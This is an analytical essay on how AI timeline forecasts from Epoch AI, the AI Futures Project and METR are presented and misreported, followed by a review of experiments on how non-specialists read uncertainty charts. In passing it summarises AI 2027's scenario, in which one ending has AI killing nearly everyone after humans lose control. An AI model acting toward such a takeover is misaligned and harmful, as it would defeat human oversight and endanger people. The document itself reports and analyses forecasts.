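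Using superforecasters' views on spending and algorithms from the 2022 tournament moved the median from 2036 to 2065 and gave a 53% chance by 2070. Cotra's model had given 35% with similar inputs from the same people, so the choice of model made a difference of 18 percentage points.

According to Epoch AI's public log of corrections, its graphs assumed until January 2024 that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. The outputs that Hadshar recorded in 2023 include an 80% chance of arrival by 2100, which would have been 100% under that assumption. The graph and the table therefore seem to have shown different distributions on the same page.

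In March 2024, less than a year after launch, Epoch AI switched off the controls because they didn't work with its new website. The page now shows fixed results and a link to the code, while the plain table from January 2023 still works as before. The page's explanation is also inconsistent. The main text gives an 80% interval of 146% to 246% for yearly growth in spending, but the technical specification further down still implies 34% to 91%, the range that Epoch AI says it replaced in October 2023. A reader who rebuilt the model from the specification would therefore get slower growth.

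### More than forty settings

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced a larger adjustable model that covers the whole economy. In it, investment buys computation, which automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Readers can change the settings in an online "playground" and see how the projected paths of automation, investment and growth change. The model has over forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*.

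Its charts, unlike the 2023 table, show a single path for each set of inputs, with no probability attached. Epoch AI calls the results conditional forecasts and says they aren't its own predictions. The default settings have the world immediately spending 20% of its output on AI, a result Epoch AI described as unrealistic at launch.

Choosing the settings takes specialist knowledge. One of the most important is the computation needed to automate every task, which the user enters as a power of ten. The default is 36.5, taken from Cotra's 2020 report, with a plausible range of 33 to 41. Lowering it by only 1 cuts the requirement to a tenth.

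An optional setting for investors' beliefs could mislead even a careful user, because the model sets the actual limit on automation to the highest level that investors consider possible. Suppose she enters a 50% chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it can do everything. The chart will always show automation reaching 100%, though she might expect it to level off earlier in most cases. The lower limits she entered make investors more cautious and slow automation, but they don't change its final level.

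In its guide to the playground, Epoch AI adds that some combinations of settings cause calculation errors. It advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. This is sound advice for an economist, but a non-specialist doesn't know which results should be surprising, and those are the results people are most likely to share.

Readers who aren't specialists also need to know what the modellers believe. Nguyen (2024), drawing on the practice of climate scientists, argues that when policy depends on model outputs, experts should translate them into judgments about the real world rather than present them raw as projections. Epoch AI says that neither model represents its overall view, but it doesn't put that view beside the output. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, from the AI Futures Project, does show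 the modellers' own forecasts beside their model's output.

### Staff opinions and scored forecasts

Epoch AI's staff have given their own views in other formats. Epoch AI's podcast episode *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025) is a conversation between Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had the longest and shortest timelines on the team. Their timelines for key milestones differed by a factor of two or three. Listeners learn why the two disagree, which the 2023 table couldn't show, but the episode is four hours long. Both researchers have since left, according to the page for Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, so the episode is no longer a guide to what Epoch AI's staff think.

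The article about AI taking a researcher's job gives probabilities by date for AI completing particular pieces of the author's own work, such as rebuilding the GATE playground. A task counts as done only if the author would use the result in practice. Few timeline forecasts have such a clearly defined event, and this one will be easy to check. It covers only one person's tasks, and the author warns against reading it as a forecast of when the whole job will disappear.

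Epoch AI has also scored other people's forecasts, working with the AI Futures Project and the newsletter AI Digest. In a survey that opened around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. The results table has a column that no table of AGI dates can have yet:

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 2% (24% soon after) | 40% | 40.7% |
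| Score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The table is easy to read and shows the errors clearly. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the forecast column is a median of individual medians, and the table gives no interval for it. A reader can't tell whether $30.4 billion was beyond what most forecasters thought possible or well within their range.

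Scoring can also make a probability look like a yes-or-no prediction. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI asks what "went wrong". The forecast may still have been sound, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. The survey has too few such questions to show whether the forecasters' probabilities were too low.

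The same survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of the forecasters expected this by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. These percentages are shares of forecasters and leave out each person's own uncertainty, but in the 2023 table the dates would look like a median and a 90% quantile. If every forecaster had been as unsure as the invented one, with a sigma of 1.2 around their own median, the average of their curves wouldn't have reached 90% until about 2058.

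## How do scenario authors show that their story's date is uncertain?

Scenario writers start with a story and have to date each event in it, whereas the groups covered so far started with probabilities and then chose how to display them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that improve gradually through 2026, automate coding early in 2027 and then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within about a year. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 and one in which the leading company slows down in time to prevent this.

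AI 2027 gives its probabilities in a side panel, footnotes and research supplements. Its front page calls the story its authors' "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". On 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, the authors added a note there saying that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

The team, the AI Futures Project, forecasts several milestones, and much of the confusion about its dates comes from mixing them up:

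- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the team means by AGI.
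- Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

### Why the date stayed at 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Eli Lifland, who wrote much of the scenario with him, had a median of 2038 when drafting began and 2031 at publication, according to a record the AI Futures Project published later. The year in the title stayed the same throughout, but by publication it was the mode and no longer Kokotajlo's median.

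In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, gave two reasons for keeping its date. It was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and "it would be annoying to change". Lifland confirmed in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, although the team could adjust the story's figures for computing power late on without much trouble.

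Convenience is a poor reason to keep a date, but someone who can tell only one story might reasonably set it in the year she thinks most likely, the mode. That year can still be improbable. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least this quickly. This is compatible with 2027 being the mode, since for a lognormal wait the chance of arrival by the mode is $\Phi(-\sigma)$, which is 20% when $\sigma$ is 0.84. "Best guess" doesn't convey any of this, because most readers would probably take it to mean a date near the middle of the authors' expectations.

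"Somewhat longer" is also an understatement for Lifland. In April 2025, the story's date of mid-2027 was a little over two years away and his median of mid-2031 was more than six, so his median wait was nearly three times as long.

Lifland described a similar problem with the story's events. If there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens, a writer who picks the most likely option every month will never include an extraordinary event. Yet the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. A story written this way is therefore unrealistically calm. The team tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events. He added that critics could then have attacked each one as improbable.

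Lifland said the team wrote a specific story anyway because a concrete scenario gives people something to disagree with and reaches readers who would never finish an abstract argument. The team also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

AI 2027 has two endings, partly because its writers worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. The endings split only after AI has automated coding in 2027, so they show uncertainty about whether humans keep control but not about when the takeoff begins. A branch in which the takeoff came in 2033 would have shown co-author Eli Lifland's doubts about the date much better than a footnote could.

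### What the newspapers reported

At the end of December 2025 the team released a new model with later dates, and several newspapers reported a delay. The AI Futures Project replied on 27 January 2026 with a list of errors in five articles, including a Washington Post piece headlined "The world has a few more years":

| Error, according to the team | Guardian | Independent | Inc | Washington Post | Daily Mirror |
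|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied that the authors had been confident of 2027 | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |
| Compared the old mode with a new figure of another kind | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Took a display of Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly describes the original forecast as a prediction that 2027 was "the most likely year" for AI to automate coding. It then says that the group now expects this "in the 2030s, rather than 2027", which compares a most likely year with a different statistic, so the team's second complaint is justified. The third is harder to support here, because the article attributes the new superintelligence date of 2034 to the group's modelling and gives Kokotajlo's own prediction as "around 2030".

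The article also reports "about a three-year delay", which doesn't fit its own dates, since superintelligence arrives in 2027 in the story, seven years before 2034. But three years is close to the change in each forecaster's own median for AGI. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half years.

The Independent quotes a post by Kokotajlo as his explanation of the revision: "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". The AI Futures Project dates the post to November 2025, a month before the new model came out. The quotation also contradicts the comparison in the rest of the article. In its bullet-point summary, The Independent drops even "most likely" and writes that the project "initially predicted" superintelligence by 2027.

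The Irish Examiner republished the Guardian's article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. It says that the team "named 2027 as the year" for autonomous coding, but adds in the same sentence that this was a "most likely" guess and that some authors had longer timelines. The team's complaint that the article implied confidence is therefore only partly fair. Their other complaints are stronger here than against The Independent, because the article opens with Kokotajlo rolling back "his timeline" and then supports this with 2034, a date from Lifland's settings.

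The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame, calling the comparison between its old and new forecasts "tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A reporter would have found 2027 in the title of the old work and a single date on the front of the new website, but would have had to search for comparable figures.

### Three kinds of date from one forecast

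The team's reply included a table with three statistics for each milestone: the modal year, the median arrival date, and the "arrival date with median parameters". The last is the result of running the model once with every input set to its median value.

It would be natural to assume that a run with median inputs gives the median date, but often it doesn't. Imagine a model with two stages, one to automate coding and one to automate everything else. Each stage is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 8 years, independently of the other. The total wait is then one of nine equally likely values:

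| | Second stage: 1 year | Second stage: 3 years | Second stage: 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage: 1 year** | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| **First stage: 3 years** | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| **First stage: 8 years** | 9 | 11 | 16 |

The run with median inputs is the centre cell, 6 years, but the median of the nine totals is 9 years. The median total is higher because one slow stage is enough to make the whole wait long, and five of the nine combinations include at least one slow stage. Counting from the start of 2026, the median-input run would give the start of 2032, and the true median would be the start of 2035. The error would go the other way if the two stages were alternative routes to the same goal. Only the quicker one would then matter, so the median-input run would give 3 years and the true median would be 1 year.

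The same effect probably explains why the newspapers' 2034 date for superintelligence was earlier than the dates Lifland gave for TED-AI, an easier milestone. His own median for TED-AI was January 2035, and he said the model's output was mid-2036. The harder milestone can't come before the easier one, but the dates make sense if 2034 came from a single run with his median parameters, which is what the team said the newspapers had used, and mid-2036 was the median of many runs.

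The team publishes both raw model outputs and what it calls all-things-considered forecasts, in which each author corrects the model for things it leaves out. Lifland forecast the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the model did and TED-AI 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model made progress between the two too slow, because it ignores AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy. He had also adjusted the model's results before April 2025. Its two variants gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that outperforms the best human coders, but he chose 2030, partly because the whole framework might be wrong.

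The team's one change to the website was to switch the front page's default run from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo's. A note in the top-left corner had explained that the earlier run used Lifland's. The switch fixes the reporters' mistake, since Kokotajlo is the author they write about. But the page still opens with one person's settings, even though the two men's medians for AGI were four years apart.

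The reply also contains a chart of both authors' AGI medians since 2018. The chart is more informative than a comparison of just two dates, but its early points are less reliable than they look on a line. Lifland guessed Kokotajlo's first median, 2070, from a 30% chance by 2040 on Metaculus. The point for November 2020 comes from a remark about when it will be too late to change course, and the point for November 2023 comes from a question about automating remote jobs. Lifland lists the source of each point under the chart, so readers can check them.

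### A range that isn't an interval

People can soon compare a dated story with events, which gives it one advantage over a curve. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as in the story. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, after more data came in.

They then stretched the story's timeline to match the slower pace. In the original, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it runs from 32 to 51 months after publication, or "from late-2027 to mid-2029". At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

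In "late-2027 to mid-2029", the first date is when the takeoff starts and the second is when it ends. The range looks like the ones Metaculus prints after its dates, but it has no probability attached, and a longer range would mean a slower takeoff rather than a less certain forecast. The stretched dates also don't account for the slowdown that Lifland and Kokotajlo expected in the growth of computing power and research staff. They got the 65% by averaging within categories of prediction first. A plain average over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median gives 84%.

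### One parameter and 21 years

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 lets readers enter their own parameter values, as the models from Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI did. A METR researcher's February 2026 post, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and explains why the larger number worried him. Changing one of those 33 parameters can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

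The parameter concerns METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. The length has been doubling every few months, and the question is whether each doubling needs more or less progress than the one before. If progress is steady, the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the last, then $n$ doublings take

$$d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

months, or simply $nd$ when $r = 1$. Ten doublings would turn a three-hour task into about a year and a half of full-time work. With a first doubling of 5 months, they take 2.7 years if $r$ is 0.9, 4.2 years if it is 1 and 6.6 years if it is 1.1. A few years of noisy data can't easily distinguish these values, and the difference grows with every extra doubling that the forecaster thinks necessary.

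METR's simpler model drops this measure and asks what fraction of AI research tasks AI can do. The fraction $f$ rises along an S-shaped curve as "effective compute" grows, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E/CS)^{v}}$$

where $C$ is computing power, $S$ is software efficiency, $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly more effective compute turns into more automation. Automation speeds up research in turn. If AI does half the tasks almost instantly, the human researchers have half as much to do and the work goes twice as fast. At 99% it goes a hundred times as fast, provided the humans' remaining 1% is the only bottleneck.

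This model has uncertain inputs too. METR puts $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2. To get from half of the tasks to 99% of them, effective compute must then grow about a thousandfold at the low end of that range and about 240 millionfold at the high end. On METR's assumptions, effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026. At that rate, the growth would take roughly 3 years at the low end and 7.5 years at the high end, which is a large uncertainty but much smaller than 21 years.

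METR's charts show 40 runs as separate lines, each with its own randomly drawn inputs. Each line represents 2.5% of the probability, so readers can estimate the chance of reaching 99% by a given year by counting the lines that have reached it. Another chart shows how the median date changes with each input while the others vary. In that chart, $v$ and the rate at which software gets harder to improve have large effects, and the other inputs have modest ones.

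The median from the 40 lines (METR gives it as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another) still needs careful reading. METR deliberately made the date later by using three cautious assumptions, including one that AI never automates all of the research. Its researcher, who spent about 15 hours on the whole project, doesn't put much weight on the exact date. The date is also for 99% automation, which isn't one of the AI Futures Project's milestones, so the gap between the two models' dates isn't simply a difference of opinion. He is much more confident that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

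### Three authors on one chart

By spring, the delay that newspapers had reported had partly reversed. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. One of Kokotajlo's reasons was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

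In August the team dealt with the weakness that METR's researcher had pointed out. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that people strongly disagree about whether task lengths will grow faster than exponentially, and adds two other ways to estimate the date, from AI companies' revenue and from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. The update includes a simple version of the uplift method that a reader can check by hand. If the uplift is now $u$, an Automated Coder needs an uplift of $U$, and the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every $d$ months, the wait in months is

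$$d \, \log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's medians were 2, 20 and 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. Shortening the doubling time to the 3.6 months suggested by surveys of Anthropic's staff would move the date up to November 2027. His all-things-considered median was also November 2027, but he reached it by weighing the three methods in the full model.

The main chart in that update is the best display the team has produced. It overlays the density curves of three authors (the third is Brendan Halstead) for the arrival of the Automated Coder, and labels each curve with three quantiles:

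| Author | 10% | Median | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three authors' 10% dates for the Automated Coder are within five months of each other, and their 90% dates are 40 years apart. All three thought it might arrive very soon, but they disagreed about how long it could take if it didn't. Their medians are two years apart, so a reader who saw only the medians would have missed most of the disagreement.

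Readers had also learned to watch the mode, the single most likely year, perhaps too closely. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog asked why Kokotajlo's modal year had moved from 2027 to 2028. His chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen only from 25% to 23%, but when two neighbouring years are almost equally likely, a small change in the forecast can move the mode by a whole year. In the same update, the team described its timelines as slightly shorter, so anyone who looked only at the mode would have seen a delay when the forecast as a whole had moved earlier.

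### "In 2027 after all"

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland's team took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

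In the update, all the authors think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The title fits the first forecast reasonably well, except that it leaves out the condition and replaces "likely" with "will". Readers who take "intelligence explosion" to include AI that can do every kind of office work will think the authors are much surer of it than they are.

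The 35% to 65% range appears to cover the authors' individual probabilities. If so, they disagree about whether TED-AI is more likely than not to arrive in 2027. Because the range is symmetrical around 50%, the chance that TED-AI *doesn't* arrive before 2028 is also 35% to 65%.

The team uses several methods to support the date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One of them gives either July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The two dates differ slightly because a single run with every parameter set to its median doesn't necessarily give the median date across many runs with varied parameters. The full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

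This list is a poor measure of the uncertainty because the methods rely on overlapping evidence about the same few companies, so an error in that evidence could shift several of the dates together. The February date also comes from the few model runs, fewer than one in 25 in Kokotajlo's version, in which AI sped up progress that much so soon. An observation this surprising is a reason to distrust the model, including the runs that matched it. The team looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion, but says that any modelling errors are very unlikely to undermine its main claims.

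In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not by much. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 "as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility", and wrote that a plan that fails if the crucial events come later is as bad as one that needs more time than there may be. He distinguished six things people might mean by a timeline, from the development of a system with given abilities to human extinction, but used "superintelligence" loosely for both a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI.

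Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reported the 35% to 65% range accurately and defined TED-AI correctly, but then wrote, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." This summary turns a range centred on even odds into a prediction. It also replaces TED-AI, which matches top experts, with "superintelligence", which the team reserves for AI far better than those experts. The team's title encouraged him, but the numbers would have given as much support to a summary that they predict *no* superintelligence in 2027.

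Tadepalli's first objection to the forecast depends on the distinction between the two milestones. He argues that METR's evidence is about how fast AI is automating AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at research to one that matches experts in every field. That step might need data from outside AI companies that even clever research can't replace. Someone could therefore accept the team's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher and still expect TED-AI many years later.

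## What do experiments show about how non-specialists read these displays?

Tadepalli turned a range centred on even odds into a prediction, and several newspapers compared a mode with a median. These cases don't show how common such mistakes are or whether another display would have prevented them. Researchers can study both questions in experiments by showing different people the same distribution in different forms and comparing their answers with the correct ones.

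The experiments below concern buses, snowfall, seawater, sliding boulders and fantasy sports. None used AI timelines, and the newest appeared in 2024. Most participants were American adults recruited and paid online, so the results are better evidence about newspaper readers than about government analysts.

### Cumulative and density curves

In the oldest experiment, some people who saw only a cumulative curve got the mean badly wrong. Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people*, tested nine displays on well-educated people with little or no technical training. Participants had to read chances from a weather forecast, such as the chance of more than 2 inches of snow, according to Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*. No display was best for every question. A rusty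 knowledge of statistics didn't help, and even people with a good basic knowledge did less well than Ibrekk and Morgan would have liked.

"Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People" (Ibrekk and Morgan, 1987) recommended that, until more experiments were done, forecasters print a cumulative curve directly above a density curve, with the same horizontal scale and the mean clearly marked on both. Metaculus comes close by letting users switch between the two curves, but it doesn't show both at once.

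Marking the median would be better for AI timelines, because a forecast that gives any probability to "never" has no mean. Hardly anyone planning for AI needs the mean date, so the mistake Ibrekk and Morgan found is less worrying here than it sounds.

Cumulative curves did much better when people had to act on them. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had 408 people catch imaginary buses. Each person saw a forecast on a mock phone screen, chose when to reach the stop, and then learned when the bus had come. They repeated this up to 40 times, using the same display each time out of ten being tested. They earned coins that were converted to real money. In one scenario, they gained 8 coins per minute at home watching television and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 per minute at the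 stop.

The researchers scored each choice by its average payoff as a share of the best achievable. By the last round, people who saw a chart of 50 dots, the best display, scored about 97%, which was 5 percentage points higher than people who saw only the most likely arrival time (95% interval 2 to 8 points). Cumulative curves worked almost as well as the dots and better than density curves and intervals. The best displays also led to fewer very bad choices. According to the researchers' statistical model, more than 95% of last-round choices made with 50 dots should score above 80%, whereas the weakest choices made with intervals or no uncertainty shown would still score below 70%.

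The cumulative curve in this experiment sloped downwards. It showed the chance that the bus had not yet come, because riders want to know whether they can still catch it. For the invented forecast, such a curve would start at 100% and fall to 72% at the end of 2030 and 32% at the end of 2040. This curve would suit a student who wants to know how likely she is to finish a degree before the milestone is reached. Metaculus and the survey of AI researchers use rising curves, which Fernandes and colleagues tried while designing the experiment but left out of the final version.

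People also misread density curves by judging them by height. In *Impact of Vertical Scaling on Normal Probability Density Function Plots*, Fygenson and Padilla (2024) showed 600 people pairs of density curves for the concentrations of two chemicals in seawater. Both curves showed the same distribution, but in most pairs one was squashed to 75% or 50% of its height. Participants were asked which chemical, if either, was more likely to exceed a given level. The right answer was always "the same", because squashing a curve doesn't change the share of its area above any level. About 80% of answers were correct when the heights matched. When they didn't, roughly half of the participants or more answered incorrectly, usually by choosing the taller curve. A scale on the vertical axis helped a lot, but lines marking standard deviations didn't.

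A second experiment, with 401 people, used curves of different widths, because chart-makers don't usually squash one of two identical curves. Some popular plotting software can stretch all such curves to the same height, which saves space but gives them different areas. The odds of a correct answer were 2.6 to 5 times as high when the curves had equal areas. A vertical scale helped less than it had in the first experiment.

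The result matters when comparing density curves from successive timelines updates. If software has stretched each curve to fill its own chart, the forecast may seem to have changed when only the scale has. Giving the curves equal areas isn't always right either, because it assumes that each contains 100% of the probability. If a forecaster gives 10% to "never", the curve should have only 90% of the usual area. Cotra's chart of the "lifetime" anchor had the same problem.

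### Twenty dots

A quantile dotplot, the kind of chart that did best with the buses, replaces the area under a density curve with a small number of dots. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance, and the chart-maker places them at evenly spaced quantiles (2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on). Readers can then count instead of judging an area. The dots for the invented forecast would fall as follows:

| Period | Dots out of 20 |
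|---|---|
| 2027 to 2030 | 6 |
| 2031 to 2040 | 8 |
| 2041 to 2050 | 2 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 3 |
| After 2100 | 1 |

Someone who counts the dots up to the end of 2030 gets 30%, close to the true 28%. Because of the even spacing, a count up to any date is off by at most half a dot, or 2.5 percentage points. Dots could also show the chance of "never", which a density curve has no place for. A forecaster who gives it 10% could put two of the 20 dots in a separate box.

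*When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016), the first test of the format, found a modest benefit. People's probability estimates were about 1.15 times as precise with 20 dots as with a density curve. With 100 dots the advantage disappeared, perhaps because people stopped counting the dots and judged their area instead.

The gap was larger in a game about fantasy sports. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, showed 622 people the points that a team might score with and without a new player. People estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player. Without any line marking the mean, their average errors were:

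| Display | Average error |
|---|---|
| 20 dots | 8.6 points |
| Density curves | 12.4 points |
| Animated outcomes | 14.0 points |
| 95% intervals | 14.8 points |

The same people also decided whether to pay $1 million of play money for the player, which would improve their chance at a prize of $3.17 million. When the distributions were narrow, people decided best with density curves alone or with dots plus a line at the mean. When they were wide, people paid for the player too readily with every display, though density curves or intervals without a line did least badly. Many people who estimated the chances poorly still made good decisions. Dots weren't clearly the best display for these decisions, so a display that helps readers find "28% by 2030" may not be the one that helps them decide what to do about it.

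### Outcomes one at a time

The animated outcomes in that game are "hypothetical outcome plots", which show single outcomes drawn from the distribution, one after another. A timeline version might show 2031, then 2029, then 2058, with the date changing several times a second. Viewers can watch how often early dates appear without having to know what a curve or an interval means.

Hullman and colleagues compared this format with error bars and violin plots among 288 people, 96 for each display. (A violin plot is a density curve joined to its mirror image.) The charts showed the amount of a chemical in vials of seawater, and people estimated how often it would exceed a marked level. For a single chemical, the animation had little overall advantage:

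| Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 points off | 6 points off | 9 points off |
| 5% | 14 | 35 | 21 |
| 12% | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| 39% | 13 | 10 | 11 |

Animated displays were worse than still ones for finding the mean of a widely spread distribution. They were far better when people judged how often one chemical exceeded another, with average errors of 9 to 13 points, compared with 35 to 63 for the still displays. Animation might therefore help a reader judge which of two AI milestones will come first, but there is little reason to animate a single forecast.

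The size of these errors matters more for timelines than the ranking does. People were typically more than 10 points off on an easy question about one symmetrical distribution. Many changes that forecasters announce, such as Kokotajlo's two-point cut to his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, are too small to see reliably on a curve. Important probabilities should appear as numbers beside the chart.

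Random samples also add sampling error. METR's chart of 40 model runs is a static version of the same idea. Where the true probability is 50%, an estimate made by counting its lines would typically be off by about 8 percentage points by chance. A dotplot avoids this error because its dots sit at fixed quantiles.

### A line at the middle

Many timeline charts mark a central date, which could lead people to ignore the spread. Kale and colleagues designed their sports game to test this. Each participant played half of the rounds with a vertical line at each distribution's mean and half without.

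The lines made very little difference. They increased the average error in people's estimates by 0.8 points when the distributions were narrow, and reduced it by 1 to 1.5 points for density curves and intervals when the distributions were wide. The lines also made decisions slightly worse on average, moving the threshold at which people were willing to pay about 2 points further from the best one. Fernandes and colleagues found something similar in a pilot of the bus experiment, where adding the most likely arrival time to the display hardly changed people's choices.

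One reason may be that people ignore the spread whether or not the line is shown. Of the 442 players who gave a usable description of their method, 62% said they looked at how far apart the two distributions were and didn't mention how wide they were.

These experiments don't show that marking a median on a timeline chart is harmless. The sports distributions were symmetrical, so the median line stood at the peak, where people would probably have looked anyway. On the invented forecast, the line would stand about six years after the peak, and none of the experiments tested what readers conclude from a line like that.

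### Ranges

Metaculus's listings and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give ranges in words and numbers. The bus experiment included three text displays, each giving the most likely arrival time and one other fact, such as an 85% chance that the bus would arrive in 5 minutes or later. The versions that used 60% and 99% worked nearly as well as a display with 20 dots. The 85% version was hardly better than a display that showed no uncertainty, and people learned little from using it.

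Fernandes and colleagues don't think 60% and 99% are special. They suspect that people treated 85% as nearly certain, and point out that a single percentage can't suit every decision. Someone on the way to an important meeting needs a different safety margin from someone on the way to lunch. Likewise, the date by which there is a 10% chance of arrival may be what a safety regulator needs, but is little help to someone choosing a pension.

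Some readers also assume that every value in a range is equally likely, according to Hullman and colleagues, who cite research by Ibrekk and Morgan. This assumption would cause large errors on a lopsided forecast. The invented forecast's 80% interval, for example, runs from September 2028 to early 2064. A reader who spread the 80% evenly over those years would put the median, or even-odds date, in 2046 instead of 2035, and would give a 15% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 instead of 28%. Showing the median with the range would correct most of this error.

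Some people who see a range for the day's highest temperature in a weather forecast take its lower end to be the day's lowest temperature, according to Fernandes and colleagues. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to read "2028 to 2036" as the years when AI's arrival begins and ends. That mistake is understandable, since the AI Futures Project used a range that way when it graded its own scenario.

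Readers make a different kind of mistake with bands that describe an average. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, told 2,351 people about a contest in which whoever slides a boulder further over ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, against 100 for the standard one. Single slides varied so much (standard deviation 15.3 metres) that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

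Some people saw a 95% confidence interval for each boulder, which shows how precisely the researchers know its average. It was based on 1,000 slides, so it reached only about 1 metre either side. Others saw a 95% prediction interval, which covers 95% of single slides and reached 30 metres either side. These were the results among the people who passed an attention check and had a caption that matched their chart:

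| | Estimated chance of winning | Would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 86% | 80 Ice Dollars |
| Prediction interval | 67% | 50 Ice Dollars |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 Ice Dollars |

Both groups were too optimistic, but the people shown the narrow interval were far more so. The bootstrap band in the survey of AI researchers is this narrow kind of interval.

Two remedies helped only a little. When the caption explained both kinds of interval, the gap in what people would pay shrank from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. In a second experiment, with 1,830 people after exclusions, Hofman and colleagues drew the confidence interval on an axis tall enough for the prediction interval. Average payments fell from 88 to 70, compared with 52 for the prediction interval itself, but estimates of the chance of winning barely improved. The survey's chart has an accurate caption and a vertical axis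 with room for the full range of opinion, but neither is likely to be enough to prevent misreading.

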